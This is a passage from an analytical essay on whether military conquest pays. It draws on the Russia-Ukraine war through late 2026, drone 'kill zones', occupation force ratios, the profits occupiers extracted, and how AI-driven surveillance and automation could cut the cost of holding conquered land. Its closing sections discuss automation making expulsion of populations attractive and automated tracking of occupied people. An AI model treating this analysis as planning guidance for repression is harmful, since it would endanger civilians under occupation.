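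These examples involve large numbers of drones with limited autonomy, so they do not settle how large swarms would perform in a major battle. Arguments about that still rest mainly on models. Zagorodnyuk (2026) argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that the war in Ukraine has revolutionised how armies fight. This conflicts with Biddle's view less than it seems to, because new methods of fighting are a change in force employment. Soldiers who hide from drones, spread out more widely and send robots ahead of them are adapting the modern system to a new threat.

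### When only one side has the advantage

The 1991 and 2020 wars show what happens when one side has far better weapons and uses them far better, but not what the same weapons do when both sides have mastered them. In the invasion model, 5,000 soldiers on each side produce no breakthrough. If only the attacker acquires targeting software that cuts its losses from two soldiers per defender to one, it can attack five points with 1,000 soldiers each, lose 500 at each and get 2,500 through. If the defender catches up and restores the old ratio, the attacker can no longer break through.

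Using drones effectively takes skill as well as equipment. Ohio State University's *Cheap Weapons, Expensive Consequences* reports that in a 2025 NATO exercise, ten Ukrainian drone operators neutralised two battalions in less than a day. NATO countries could easily afford such drones, but the Ukrainians had years of practice with them. An exercise is weaker evidence than a war, though the result fits Biddle's account. Skill also spreads more slowly than cheap hardware, so an advantage in skill may last longer than one in equipment.

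A large state with time and industry can often close either gap, but a small or isolated one may not have the time, as the 44-day war showed. When both sides are equally capable, the arguments on balance favour the defender once there are enough drones to cover the front. The main exception is missile bombardment that defences cannot reliably stop, which can do great damage but does not occupy territory.

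Under the conquest condition, this difference can decide whether an attack is worthwhile. In the earlier example, with automated policing and no nuclear retaliation, the territory was worth a net 70 to the conqueror, the war cost 30 and outside penalties cost 5, so the attacker needed at least a 50 per cent chance of winning. If machines replaced enough soldiers to cut the cost of the war to 20, the attacker would need only a 36 per cent chance. At that lower cost, an attacker with a one-sided lead might have a 90 per cent chance of winning and expect a surplus of 38. But if the defender's drones cut the chance to 30 per cent, the attacker would expect to lose 4.

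## What Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows about conquest

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022, is the largest attempt since 1945 to subdue a whole recognised state by force. Russia had more than three times Ukraine's population and the world's largest stock of nuclear weapons. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and no ally was bound to fight for it. The war was still going on in early December 2026. Ukraine had lost control of about a fifth of its land, but it had kept its government and its foreign policy, so it had not died by Fazal's criterion.

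### The course of the war

Russia first tried to win within days. On the first morning airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, on the edge of Kyiv, while armoured columns drove towards the capital from Belarus. Ukrainian artillery made the runway too dangerous for transport planes, and the columns stalled on the roads north of the city. By early April Russia had pulled all its forces out of the north.

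Ukraine took back more land that autumn. In September 2022 its army broke through a thinly held line in the Kharkiv region and recovered thousands of square kilometres in a few weeks. In November, weeks after Moscow had declared Kherson and three other regions part of Russia, Russian troops left the city of Kherson because Ukrainian guided rockets had damaged the bridges that supplied them. It was the only regional capital they had captured since February.

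Ukraine's next large offensive failed. In June 2023 its brigades, some of them with new Western tanks, attacked south, hoping to reach the Sea of Azov and split the Russian-held area in two. They ran into deep minefields under fire from artillery, helicopters and drones. By the autumn they had recovered a few hundred square kilometres and were still far from the sea.

Rough estimates from public maps of the front show how early most of the movement came:

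| Date | Share of Ukraine under Russian control |
|---|---|
| Before 24 February 2022 (Crimea and part of the Donbas) | about 7% |
| Late March 2022 | about 27% |
| Mid-November 2022 | about 18% |
| End of 2023 | about 18% |
| End of November 2026 | about 19% |

Russia regained the initiative in early 2024 but has advanced very slowly since. CSIS's *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* puts the average pace of Russia's main offensives at 15 to 70 metres a day. The fastest, from Avdiivka to Pokrovsk, covered just under 50 kilometres in nearly two years. British and French troops averaged 80 metres a day on the Somme in 1916, according to CSIS's *Russia's Battlefield Woes in Ukraine*.

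Russia's advance almost stopped in 2026. Barros and Stepanenko (2026), of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American group that maps the front, calculate that Russia gained 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025 but only 2.9 a day from January to April 2026. In April it lost more territory than it took, for the first time since the summer of 2023. Its net gains from May to November averaged about 10.5 square kilometres a month, according to an AFP analysis in Arab News, *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. These rates imply that Russia gained roughly 420 square kilometres from January to November, less than a tenth of what it took in 2025.

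Russia's main effort that autumn was against Dobropillia, a small town in the west of the Donetsk region. NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) reports ISW's judgement that Russia kept a slight initiative only there, and that an advance from the town to the larger city of Kramatorsk would take years, if it could succeed at all. Russian troops had been fighting inside Kostiantynivka for more than a year without securing it. Further north, a Ukrainian offensive called Operation Vivaldi pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometres over several months, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026). President Zelensky claims a larger success in the south-east, with 875 square kilometres retaken since January, according to Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre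 y perdió terreno* (2026).

### Why the front barely moves

Each side can see and hit almost anything that moves near the front. The Institute for the Study of War calls this area the kill zone. In 2026 it defined the zone as the ground within 15 to 25 kilometres of the front line, where drones are numerous enough to endanger any person or vehicle.

The killing usually starts with a reconnaissance drone, which circles over the zone and sends video to its crew. When the crew spots a truck or a few soldiers, it passes the location to others, who fly an attack drone into the target or fire artillery at it. Attack drones are cheap enough that a crew can use one on a single soldier and send another if the first misses.

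This makes breakthroughs very hard, because the drones find the troops, vehicles and supplies that an attacker gathers beforehand. Re: Russia, a Russian émigré analysis project, adds that supplying a large formation inside the zone is also nearly impossible. ISW found that neither army had been able to mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres of the front.

Both armies have spread out to hide from drones. Russian soldiers now often advance in very small groups and slip between the widely spaced Ukrainian positions. Such infiltration can put a few soldiers in a village, but it rarely gives them control of it, because reinforcements and supplies have to cross the same ground. About 36 per cent of the land Russia captured in November 2026 was land its soldiers had infiltrated earlier but not secured until then.

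The slow front fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, but a defender that counterattacks loses the advantage of staying still. The zone therefore protects whoever already holds the ground, including a conqueror. Russia's early gains in the south, made before drones were so numerous, became much harder for Ukraine to reverse.

One side can sometimes weaken the other's half of the kill zone. Barros and Stepanenko argue that Ukraine did this in 2026 by systematically attacking the Russian drone crews, sensors and supplies behind the front. They also argue that the war was entering a new phase in which limited armoured attacks were possible again. Re: Russia reported in March that Ukraine had stretched the kill zone to 50 or 60 kilometres, mainly with drones that Russian jamming could no longer easily stop. It also mentions bad weather and a shortage of Russian soldiers in some sectors, so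 drones were not the only cause of Ukraine's gains. Russia tried its own armoured attacks in November, using the autumn weather as cover, but gained little.

### How many casualties drones cause

The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) cites a report from the French Institute of International Relations, which estimates that drones caused less than 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and up to 80 per cent in 2025. In June 2026, the Kyiv Independent also put the share at around 80 per cent.

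These estimates are hard to check. Drone crews film their attacks, but nobody films most wounds from shells and mines, so any count that relies on video will exaggerate the drones' share. It is also unclear how to count a soldier whom a drone found and a shell killed. A leak from Russia's statistics agency offers a partial check. According to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces have advanced in two areas of Donetsk Oblast*, journalists at the Russian outlet Important Stories found 194,885 combat deaths with a recorded cause in the leaked data, and explosions or shrapnel caused 177,009 of them (91 per cent). This is consistent with drones causing a large share of deaths, but the category also includes deaths from shells, rockets and mines.

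The rise in drones' share of casualties matters more here than the exact figure. If drones caused under a tenth of casualties in 2022, they cannot be the main reason Russia failed to take Kyiv.

### How much of the fighting is automatic

People still fly most attack drones and choose most targets, but software now does parts of the job. On some drones, the pilot marks a target on the screen and an onboard computer steers the last few hundred metres, where jamming is most likely to break the radio link. Others navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with a stored map. Software also picks out vehicles in drone video, so analysts do not have to watch all of it.

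Some drones resist jamming without being autonomous. Both armies fly large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal. Ukraine's better resistance to jamming in 2026 is therefore only partly evidence about AI.

Drones that coordinate with one another were still rare in 2025. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used coordination software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Most predictions about future war involve much larger swarms.

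Ground robots mostly carry supplies forward and bring wounded soldiers back, which spares people some of the most dangerous journeys in the kill zone. Some also lay mines or carry machine guns. A Ukrainian brigade said that in December 2024 it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with only ground robots and drones. The Ukrainian official whom Defense One quoted in 2026 described such combined attacks as widespread, but occupying and holding a position still falls mostly to infantry. Russia's troop losses in the autumn of 2026 suggest that its attacks, at least, depended heavily on people.

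### What the ground has cost

This section measures Russia's advances in casualties per square kilometre gained. United24 Media cites CSIS figures for the area gained, 3,604 square kilometres in 2024 and 4,831 in 2025, and gives about 35,000 Russian casualties a month in 2025, or about 420,000 for the year. Re: Russia suggests that casualties were also above 400,000 in 2024. For late 2026, the areas come from ISW and the casualty counts from Ukraine's General Staff.

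| Period | Net gain per month (sq km) | Russian casualties per month | Casualties per net sq km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 300 | about 33,000 | about 110 |
| 2025 | 403 | about 35,000 | about 87 |
| October 2026 | −27 | over 54,000 | none, since Russia lost ground |
| November 2026 | 20 | 68,104 | 3,424 |

The last figure, which ISW publishes, is arithmetically correct but misleading, because when the net gain is close to zero, a small change in it greatly changes the ratio. If Russia had gained 2 square kilometres in November instead of 20, the ratio would have been about 34,000 casualties per square kilometre.

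It is more useful to divide casualties by all the land Russia captured in the month, without subtracting what it lost elsewhere. Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026) gives ISW's total for November as 196.51 square kilometres, which makes 347 casualties per square kilometre. The October figure is about 386. Russia must have captured at least as much land in 2025 as its net gain, so it suffered at most about 87 casualties per square kilometre that year. The rate therefore seems to have risen at least fourfold.

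Both inputs are uncertain. ISW estimates that Ukraine retook or cleared 214.21 square kilometres in November, more than Russia captured, yet it records a net Russian gain, probably because the Ukrainian total includes land that Russian soldiers had entered but never controlled. Russian sources claim larger captures. In Lenta.ru's *Стала известна площадь взятых армией России под контроль территорий в ноябре* (2026), a retired officer from the Russian-backed Luhansk militia puts the month's total at about 300 square kilometres, which would lower the ratio to 227 casualties per square kilometre.

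The casualty counts come largely from Ukraine, which has a reason to exaggerate them. CSIS's *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts* warns that all sides have such incentives. Even if the true figure for November were a third lower and the Russian claim about territory were right, there would be about 150 casualties per square kilometre, still well above the figure for 2025. But some of these soldiers died defending positions or far behind the front, so none of the ratios strictly measures casualties from attacks.

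Two estimates of Russian deaths agree fairly well. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* estimates as many as 450,000 deaths and 1.4 million casualties by June 2026. Russian losses were above 40,000 a month from July. If deaths made up the same share of these losses as in the CSIS estimate, the total by the end of September would be about 490,000. The leaked Russian records contain nearly 500,000 deaths up to 28 September.

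Ukraine has also suffered heavy casualties. In early 2026 LBC reported nearly 1.8 million combined casualties. Subtracting CSIS's figure of 1.2 million for Russia leaves about 600,000 for Ukraine. Relative to prewar population, Ukraine's losses were nearly twice as large as Russia's. A long war of attrition could therefore exhaust Ukraine first, even if Russia loses more soldiers in every battle.

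### Whether Russia failed through bad planning

Russia's failure at Kyiv may have had more to do with its plan than with the difficulty of conquest. In a 2022 report on the war's opening months for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues concluded that Moscow expected to overrun Ukraine in ten days and be ready to annex it by August. To keep the plan secret, commanders told many units only hours beforehand that they were going to war. Troops drove towards Kyiv in road columns, expecting a Ukrainian collapse that did not happen. They failed even though they outnumbered Ukrainian soldiers north of the capital by about twelve to one.

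With a numerical advantage of that size, Russia might have taken Kyiv if it had attacked competently. Ukraine might have kept fighting after losing the city, but Russia could have installed a client government there and claimed that the war was over. Russia's failure in 2022 is therefore weak evidence that a large state cannot quickly overthrow a neighbour's government. It better fits Biddle's account of the Gulf War, in which mistakes become disastrous when the other side can exploit them.

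Poor planning explains much less of what came later. By 2024 Russia had called up 300,000 reservists, moved its factories to war production and given up hope of a quick Ukrainian collapse. Its generals still made mistakes, including false reports of captured towns, but they had two years to correct the original plan. Even so, Russian forces could not take more than about 400 square kilometres a month. The kill zone, together with Ukraine's skill and numbers, better explains the slow advance in that period.

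A bad forecast can also make conquest look worthwhile when it is not. In the earlier example, a territory was worth a net 70 to the conqueror and outside penalties were 5. A government that expects a 90 per cent chance of winning and war losses of 10 expects a surplus of 48. If the war losses are really 100, even certain victory leaves it 35 worse off. But losses already suffered no longer count in the decision to continue, so a government may reasonably fight on for a few more towns even if starting the war was a mistake.

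### Whether conquest is infeasible or only slow

The war does not support the claim that conquest has become infeasible. Russia took Crimea in 2014 and has held a large part of south-eastern Ukraine since 2022, where it also has to police the population. Movement through the kill zone is difficult but possible. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* describes new Ukrainian methods of combining weapons in an attack, and Ukraine's gains in 2026 suggest that some of them work.

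But Russia could hardly take a whole state of Ukraine's size at this pace. About 489,000 square kilometres of Ukraine are outside Russian control. At the pace of 2025, its best recent year, Russia would need about a century to take the rest. At that year's rate of 87 casualties per square kilometre, it would suffer more than 42 million casualties, equal to over a quarter of its population.

These figures do not predict how the war will end, because armies can break suddenly. In the First World War, the front in France barely moved for three years before 1918, then moved quickly in the last months. If Ukraine ran out of soldiers or ammunition, Russia could advance much faster than it has since 2024. But in 2026 the strain was more visible on the Russian side, where recruits no longer replaced losses, according to Ukrainian commanders cited by Re: Russia.

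An attacker whose army advances slowly can also gain land by negotiation. Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026 for their first three-way talks since February. Moscow wanted Ukraine to hand over the rest of the Donbas, which the Russian army had failed to capture, according to *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас* (Главред). Late that month Zelensky offered to stop the fighting along the existing front line but refused to recognise any annexation (Antena 3, *Zelenski spune că Ucraina este pregătită pentru o încetare a focului*). Moscow had not answered directly by 30 November, according to *Trump calls Kyiv's front-line ceasefire offer positive* (Vivdych, 2026). There was still no ceasefire on 4 December, when American, European and Ukrainian officials met to prepare for further talks (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe,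 Ukraine, US meet to align positions*).

A ceasefire on that line would leave Russia with most of the territory it has conquered, and Ukraine would remain independent. "Feasible but slow" therefore fairly describes taking border regions, but not eliminating the state, which Russia attempted only in the first weeks and has not come close to achieving since.

### How far the lesson extends

The strongest objection is that the two sides were too evenly matched for the war to show much about superiority. ISW describes the distribution of drones between them as relatively equal. Each side has copied the other's successful inventions, often within months, so neither has kept a large lead for long. Ukraine also received weapons, money and intelligence from dozens of countries. Russia's nuclear weapons helped keep those countries' armies out of the war, but did not stop Ukraine from attacking the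 bombers that carry some of those weapons.

Outside help matters, but evidence from 2026 suggests that it need not come mainly from the United States. The Trump administration has cut American military and financial aid, according to Proto Thema's *«Ο χρόνος τελειώνει»*, yet Russia advanced more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. European aid and Ukraine's own drone factories probably made up for much of the lost American aid. We can't tell from this how Ukraine would have fared without any outside help.

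The best available evidence of what a technological lead can achieve comes from periods when one side briefly had one. Guided rockets helped Ukraine recover Kherson in 2022, and drones that resisted jamming helped it gain ground in 2026. Both leads moved the front, the second by perhaps 15 kilometres in several months, but neither caused the Russian army to collapse. These were small leads in single weapons over an enemy that could adapt. The war has not tested a much larger lead, such as the ability to find most of the defender's drone crews in the first hours while hiding one's own forces. A state with that ability would face a very different kill zone.

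Ukraine's size also helped it survive. In the first five weeks Russia overran about 20 per cent of the country, or some 120,000 square kilometres. Ukraine could lose that much and still have a capital, an army and a long border with friendly states. Estonia and Latvia together cover about 110,000 square kilometres. Even an invasion that went as badly as Russia's could occupy a small state completely before a stable front formed, if it took as much land.

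## What it costs to hold conquered territory and what it yields

Estonia and Latvia together have about 3.2 million people. An army that overran both countries would have to keep them from driving it out (*H* in the conquest condition) and get enough from the territory (*G*) to justify the effort. *H* includes the pay of soldiers and officials, the lives of those the resistance kills, and what they all could have produced at home.

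### Why an occupier needs so many people

An occupier cannot easily tell resisters from everyone else. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas calls this the identification problem in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). Local people often know who is storing weapons or whose son has joined the partisans, but Kalyvas argues that they inform only when the occupier controls their area firmly enough to protect them from revenge. Soldiers who patrol by day and return to base at night leave informers exposed, so the occupier has to station people in every town and most villages.

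An occupier without informers tends to punish people indiscriminately. Kalyvas thinks this usually backfires, because people who may be shot whatever they do have a reason to join the side that offers them protection. The evidence is mixed. Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random with similar unshelled villages, and found that insurgent attacks fell by about a quarter in the shelled ones. In March 1949 the Soviet Union deported about 90,000 people from the Baltic states, many of them relatives or supporters of the partisans, and the partisans never recovered. A government willing to punish this broadly needs less information than one that wants to arrest only the guilty.

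Because the occupier has to be present wherever people live, the force it needs depends more on the size of the population than on the number of guerrillas. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, compared the two for a range of cases, counting soldiers and police together:

| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| Police in the United States | 2.3 |
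| American constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 |
| UN mission in Cambodia | 2.2 |
| Indian forces in Punjab, during the Sikh insurgency | 5.7 |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 |

The last two cases gave rise to a widely used rule that an occupier needs 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) credits the rule to Quinlivan, although in 1995 he called his cases suggestive rather than definitive. By this rule, holding Estonia and Latvia together would take 64,000 personnel, which Russia could probably find. Holding a country of 40 million people, roughly Ukraine's population before 2022, would take 800,000. Russia invaded Ukraine with at most about 190,000, or fewer than 5 per 1,000 inhabitants.

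The occupier's whole army has to be larger still, because soldiers need rest and training. Quinlivan calculates that if a third of an army is deployed at any time, on six-month tours, each soldier gets a year at home between tours. On that schedule, keeping 800,000 soldiers in place takes an army of 2.4 million. An occupier needs fewer of its own soldiers if it recruits local people, and the high ratios usually include these recruits. Of the 111,000 full-time personnel in Malaya, about 71,000 were police, most of them recruited locally.

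### How well troop numbers predict success

Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), using 171 campaigns since the First World War. He found that campaigns with more troops per inhabitant had somewhat better results, but the relationship was weak and there was no threshold at 20 per 1,000. The Dupuy Institute got a clearer result from 83 cases by comparing troops with insurgents instead of inhabitants. Governments with more than ten troops for every insurgent nearly always won. But that ratio is less useful for planning, because an occupier cannot know in advance how many people will take up arms, and an occupier that is already winning will face fewer insurgents.

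The weak relationship Friedman found between troop numbers and success may also understate how much troops matter, because governments send more troops to the places where resistance is strongest. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that foreign forces need more troops per inhabitant than a government fighting at home, and that foreign forces relying on coercion need more than those trying to win people over.

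Therefore, 800,000 is a rough estimate of the force needed when a large part of a population of 40 million resists. If hardly anyone resists, a force closer to the size of the constabulary in Germany, relative to population, may be enough. For 40 million people, that would be about 90,000.

### Iraq and Afghanistan

American officials argued publicly about force ratios before the invasion of Iraq. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told the Senate in February 2003 that the occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called this "wildly off the mark". Quinlivan's estimate that year was 500,000 foreign troops for 25 million Iraqis.

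In October 2003 there were 6 foreign troops per 1,000 people in Iraq and 0.5 per 1,000 in Afghanistan, according to StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2003). StrategyPage judged that most of Iraq was at peace and that smaller forces could succeed because of the quality of their troops. The Iraqi insurgency then grew for more than three years.

Violence in Iraq fell steeply after 2007, when the United States sent about 30,000 more troops. By then Sunni tribes and former insurgents had also begun to work with the Americans, and about 100,000 people eventually joined their local guard units. Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro compared the timing of the two changes area by area in *Testing the Surge* (2012) and concluded that neither would have been enough alone. The guards knew who the remaining insurgents were, and American troops protected the guards from reprisals, which is close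 to what Kalyvas's theory predicts.

Afghanistan shows that a high ratio of troops to inhabitants does not guarantee control. In 2011 the country had about 30 million people, about 130,000 foreign troops and, on paper, more than 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police, or at least 14 per 1,000 inhabitants. But many of the Afghans on the payroll did not exist or did not fight, and the Taliban could retreat into Pakistan. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, before the last American troops had left.

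The American government's inspector for Afghan reconstruction put the cost of the war in Afghanistan at $837 billion in military spending and $145 billion in aid. In Iraq, the Congressional Research Service counted about $815 billion in war spending by 2014, most of it after Saddam Hussein fell. Iraq's oil exports earned roughly $350 billion from 2004 to 2011. The United States did not take this money, but the occupation would have lost a large sum even if it had taken all of it.

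These wars came at the end of a long decline in how often governments defeated insurgents. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), a study of 286 insurgencies since 1800, Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson show that governments won about 80 per cent of the time before the First World War and about 40 per cent after it. They attribute much of the decline to mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies walked, and bought or took their food locally, so soldiers met the people they were trying to control and learned who was who. A mechanised army travels in vehicles and gets its fuel and food from distant depots, so its soldiers have little contact with the population.

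Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne, which had few armoured vehicles and patrolled largely on foot, gathered more information and provoked less violence than the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry Division. The comparison is imperfect because the 4th was responsible for Saddam's home region. Nationalism, literacy and foreign help for rebels all spread during the same century, and may also have contributed to the longer trend. Lyall and Wilson control for foreign help, and also find that governments lose more often when they are occupiers. On balance, their evidence makes it doubtful that better fighting machines will lower *H*, though machines that watch people and identify suspects might have a different effect.

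### Occupiers that intended to leave

In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) examined 24 completed military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and judged whether each served the occupier's long-term interests well enough to justify its cost. He counted seven successes, four mixed results and thirteen failures. Six of the seven successes began at the end of the Second World War.

Edelstein argues that occupations usually need years to succeed, but that the longer they last, the more the occupied population resents them and the less patience voters at home have. This problem can be eased if the population accepts that it needs help, as after a ruinous war, if it fears an outside enemy that the occupier also fears, or if it believes the occupier's promise to leave. Japan after 1945 met all three conditions. Its cities lay in ruins, the Soviet Union was close by, and the initial force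 of 450,000 American troops was there to prepare the country for self-government. Koreans, by contrast, had just escaped Japanese rule and wanted independence at once, and the American occupation there won little support.

Less ambitious occupations did not succeed more often. Of the seven that aimed only to stop the territory from becoming a threat, one succeeded and one had mixed results, while nine of the seventeen that also tried to rebuild the country's politics and economy succeeded at least in part. The numbers are small, and most of the occupations that benefited from the Soviet threat were among the ambitious ones.

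A conqueror that annexes territory cannot promise to leave, so it fails to meet one of Edelstein's three conditions for a successful occupation. But Edelstein left out annexations, colonies, Germany's wartime rule of France and the Soviet Union's control of eastern Europe, because these occupiers meant to stay. The thirteen failed occupations he counted are therefore weak evidence about rulers willing to be much more brutal to keep what they had taken.

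### What ruthless occupiers extracted

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied cases including German conquests in both world wars, the Japanese empire, Soviet control of eastern Europe, and the 1923 French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district. He concludes that an invader can exploit an industrial society profitably if it is willing to repress opposition and force people to cooperate. He considers it conservative to value a conquered industrial country at half the economic worth of a committed ally of the same size.

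Liberman argues that modern societies are easier to rule than rural ones, contrary to the usual view. People in an industrial city depend on wages, electricity and food from elsewhere, and an occupier can cut off all three. A farmer in the mountains is harder to control because he can feed himself and hide a rifle. In a modern society, the occupier can also use the government's existing tax records and lists of addresses. Factory owners and officials have a lot to lose, so many of them keep working under occupation.

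France paid Germany 479 billion francs between 1940 and 1944, according to research by Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*. In 1943 the payments equalled 55.5 per cent of French output. Germany kept Marshal Pétain as head of the French state because he helped keep the population passive. In 1942 it had only a few thousand of its own police in France, compared with about 100,000 French police. Gillingham's *The Politics of Business in the Economic Grossraum* puts the yield from Germany's whole European economic sphere at 80.1 billion Reichsmarks by March 1944. In the Netherlands, industrial production did not fall until after 1941.

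Other empires have also ruled cheaply through local administrations. Denmark kept its own government until August 1943 and supplied Germany with large amounts of food. In 1901 Britain held India, which had nearly 300 million people, with about 1,000 senior civil servants and an army of roughly 225,000, or fewer than one soldier per 1,000 people. Two-thirds of the soldiers were Indian. India had little industry, so ruling cheaply does not depend on the pressures that Liberman describes. It seems to require local people who gain enough from the arrangement to keep it going.

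The German figures do not prove that such an occupation could last. Germany was running down French stocks and machinery, and when it began drafting French workers for its own factories, many young men joined the Resistance to escape. A conqueror that takes more therefore tends to face a higher *H*. In the Ruhr, however, German workers' strikes ended in less than a year because their government could no longer afford to fund them, and coal deliveries then recovered.

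Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* finds Liberman's book clever but unconvincing, because it gives too little weight to the enemies that empires make. Japan's expansion led to a war with the United States, which had far more industry than Japan and its conquests combined. Soviet control of eastern Europe led to NATO and an expensive arms race. This is a good objection to the idea that conquest was profitable overall, but it concerns the penalties from other states (*T*) and later wars. It does not refute Liberman's narrower point that resistance alone did not make these territories unprofitable to hold.

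### Whether a modern economy is worth seizing

Stephen Brooks accepts in *Producing Security* (2005) that conquerors could exploit older industrial economies, but he argues that rich countries have since become much less profitable to conquer. Large firms now spread their production over many countries, so a captured factory may depend on parts, designs and customers from several others. Foreign investors can also stop putting money into the territory.

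Brooks's other main reason is that knowledge work is hard for a conqueror to exploit. A guard can count the coal a miner digs but cannot easily tell whether a chemist or programmer is doing her best work. The controls a conqueror uses to prevent resistance, such as censorship and travel limits, also slow research.

This argument is plausible but almost untested, since no one has conquered an advanced knowledge economy since Brooks's trends began. It also applies only to advanced economies. An oilfield works much the same under any owner, as Saddam Hussein knew when he invaded Kuwait. Fighting may destroy industrial assets before the conqueror can use them, as it did in 2022 at Mariupol's Azovstal plant, one of Europe's largest steelworks.

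Andrew Coe and Jonathan Markowitz argue in *Crude Calculations* (2021) that the profitability of conquest depends on how productive the conquering state already is, because it could have used the same people and capital at home. Suppose a territory yields $50 billion a year and takes 800,000 people to hold. If each of them could have produced $10,000 a year at home, the occupier gives up $8 billion in output, for a net gain of $42 billion. At $100,000 each, it gives up $80 billion and has a net loss of $30 billion. The break-even point is $62,500 per person. A rich state may therefore find conquest unprofitable even when its army would win easily.

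### What automation would do to the value of people and land

If machines did most of the work in an economy, a conqueror would need much less from the people it conquered. By 1944 more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war were working in Germany, but a state with enough robots and capable software would not need such workers. Brooks's reluctant chemist would matter less if the conqueror's AI systems could do her job. Strikes, one of the main ways conquered people have hurt occupiers, would lose much of their effect.

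Automation would also change Coe and Markowitz's calculation. While robots are scarce, an occupier that uses one as a guard gives up what it could have made in a factory. That could be a lot for a very productive AI power, which might therefore find conquest less profitable at first than other states do. Once it has plenty of robots, land, electricity or copper may limit its growth, and an additional robot at home would produce little. Using that robot as a guard would cost only what the robot takes to build and run, while the territory would supply the inputs the occupier lacked. It is hard to say whether or when an economy would reach that point.

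Natural resources are now a small part of the world economy. Resource rents, which are what oil, gas, coal, minerals and forests earn above the cost of extracting them, have been between 2 and 5 per cent of world output in most recent years, according to the World Bank. That share would probably rise if labour became cheap and demand for energy and metals grew quickly, but it would have to rise several times over before resources mattered as much to a conqueror as farmland did in 1800.

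The most tempting targets would be places with many resources and few people. By Quinlivan's rule, a mining region with 200,000 inhabitants would need 4,000 security personnel, far fewer than a country of 40 million with the same mines. A conqueror could also create such a place by driving people out. Patrick Wolfe argues in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that settlers in Australia and North America removed or killed the native inhabitants because they wanted their land more than their labour. The British in India depended on Indian taxpayers, so they had no such motive. Automation could give more conquerors the settlers' incentives, because people who add nothing to *G* still add to *H*.

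### Chip plants

Advanced chip plants are a much worse prize than oilfields, although they would seem to be the most valuable assets of all to a state that relies on AI. A power cut or a little dust can ruin weeks of production, and a few explosives can wreck equipment that takes years to replace. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, which China claims. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants itself if China invaded.

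Even an undamaged chip plant would soon have trouble operating. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and they need regular maintenance and spare parts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the machines remotely. Other essential chemicals, tools and software come from Japan and the United States. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion of Taiwan would leave the company's factories unable to operate. He had an interest in saying so, but his claim fits what Brooks says about dispersed production.

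AI might let a conqueror run a captured chip plant without help from the Dutch, the Japanese or Taiwan's engineers. A state with that ability could probably also build its own plants, which would make the captured one less valuable. It might still attack to deprive a rival of chips. It would then gain even if the plants were destroyed, so their fragility would no longer protect Taiwan.

### Buying instead of conquering

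Conquest adds less when a state can already buy a territory's output. Suppose a foreign oilfield produces $50 billion worth of oil a year, which costs $15 billion to extract. A state that buys the oil pays $50 billion. If it conquers the field, it pays only the extraction cost, so conquest saves it $35 billion a year, before the burden of holding the field. The saving is the same however badly the state needs the oil. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, if trade already brought the attacker 60, conquest would add only 40, and *H* would have to fall below 40 for the attacker to gain.

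An AI power with a fast-growing economy could pay high prices for minerals, electricity or long leases on land, and many governments would be glad to sell. But some things are not for sale. Denmark sold its Caribbean islands to the United States in 1917 but refused in 2019 even to discuss selling Greenland. Sellers can also change their minds. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until it cut off sales in the summer of 1941, and that December Japan went to war, largely to take the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Liberman expects wars of conquest to become more likely when protectionism spreads, because a state already shut out of foreign markets has less trade to lose by fighting.

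## Whether automated surveillance and policing can replace soldiers and collaborators

An attacker that cannot buy what a territory produces has to hold the territory, and much of the burden of holding it (*H*) is the people it takes. AI can lower *H* by doing work that soldiers, police and informers now do, but how much it can do depends on the task:

| Task | What current systems do | What still takes people | What robots would have to do |
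|---|---|---|---|
| Identify people | Match faces, fingerprints and phones to a database | Registering the population, dealing with people who have no match | Go from door to door and register the unwilling |
| Track them | Log faces, phones and cars as they pass sensors | Repairing sensors, following people who carry no phone | Patrol where there are no cameras |
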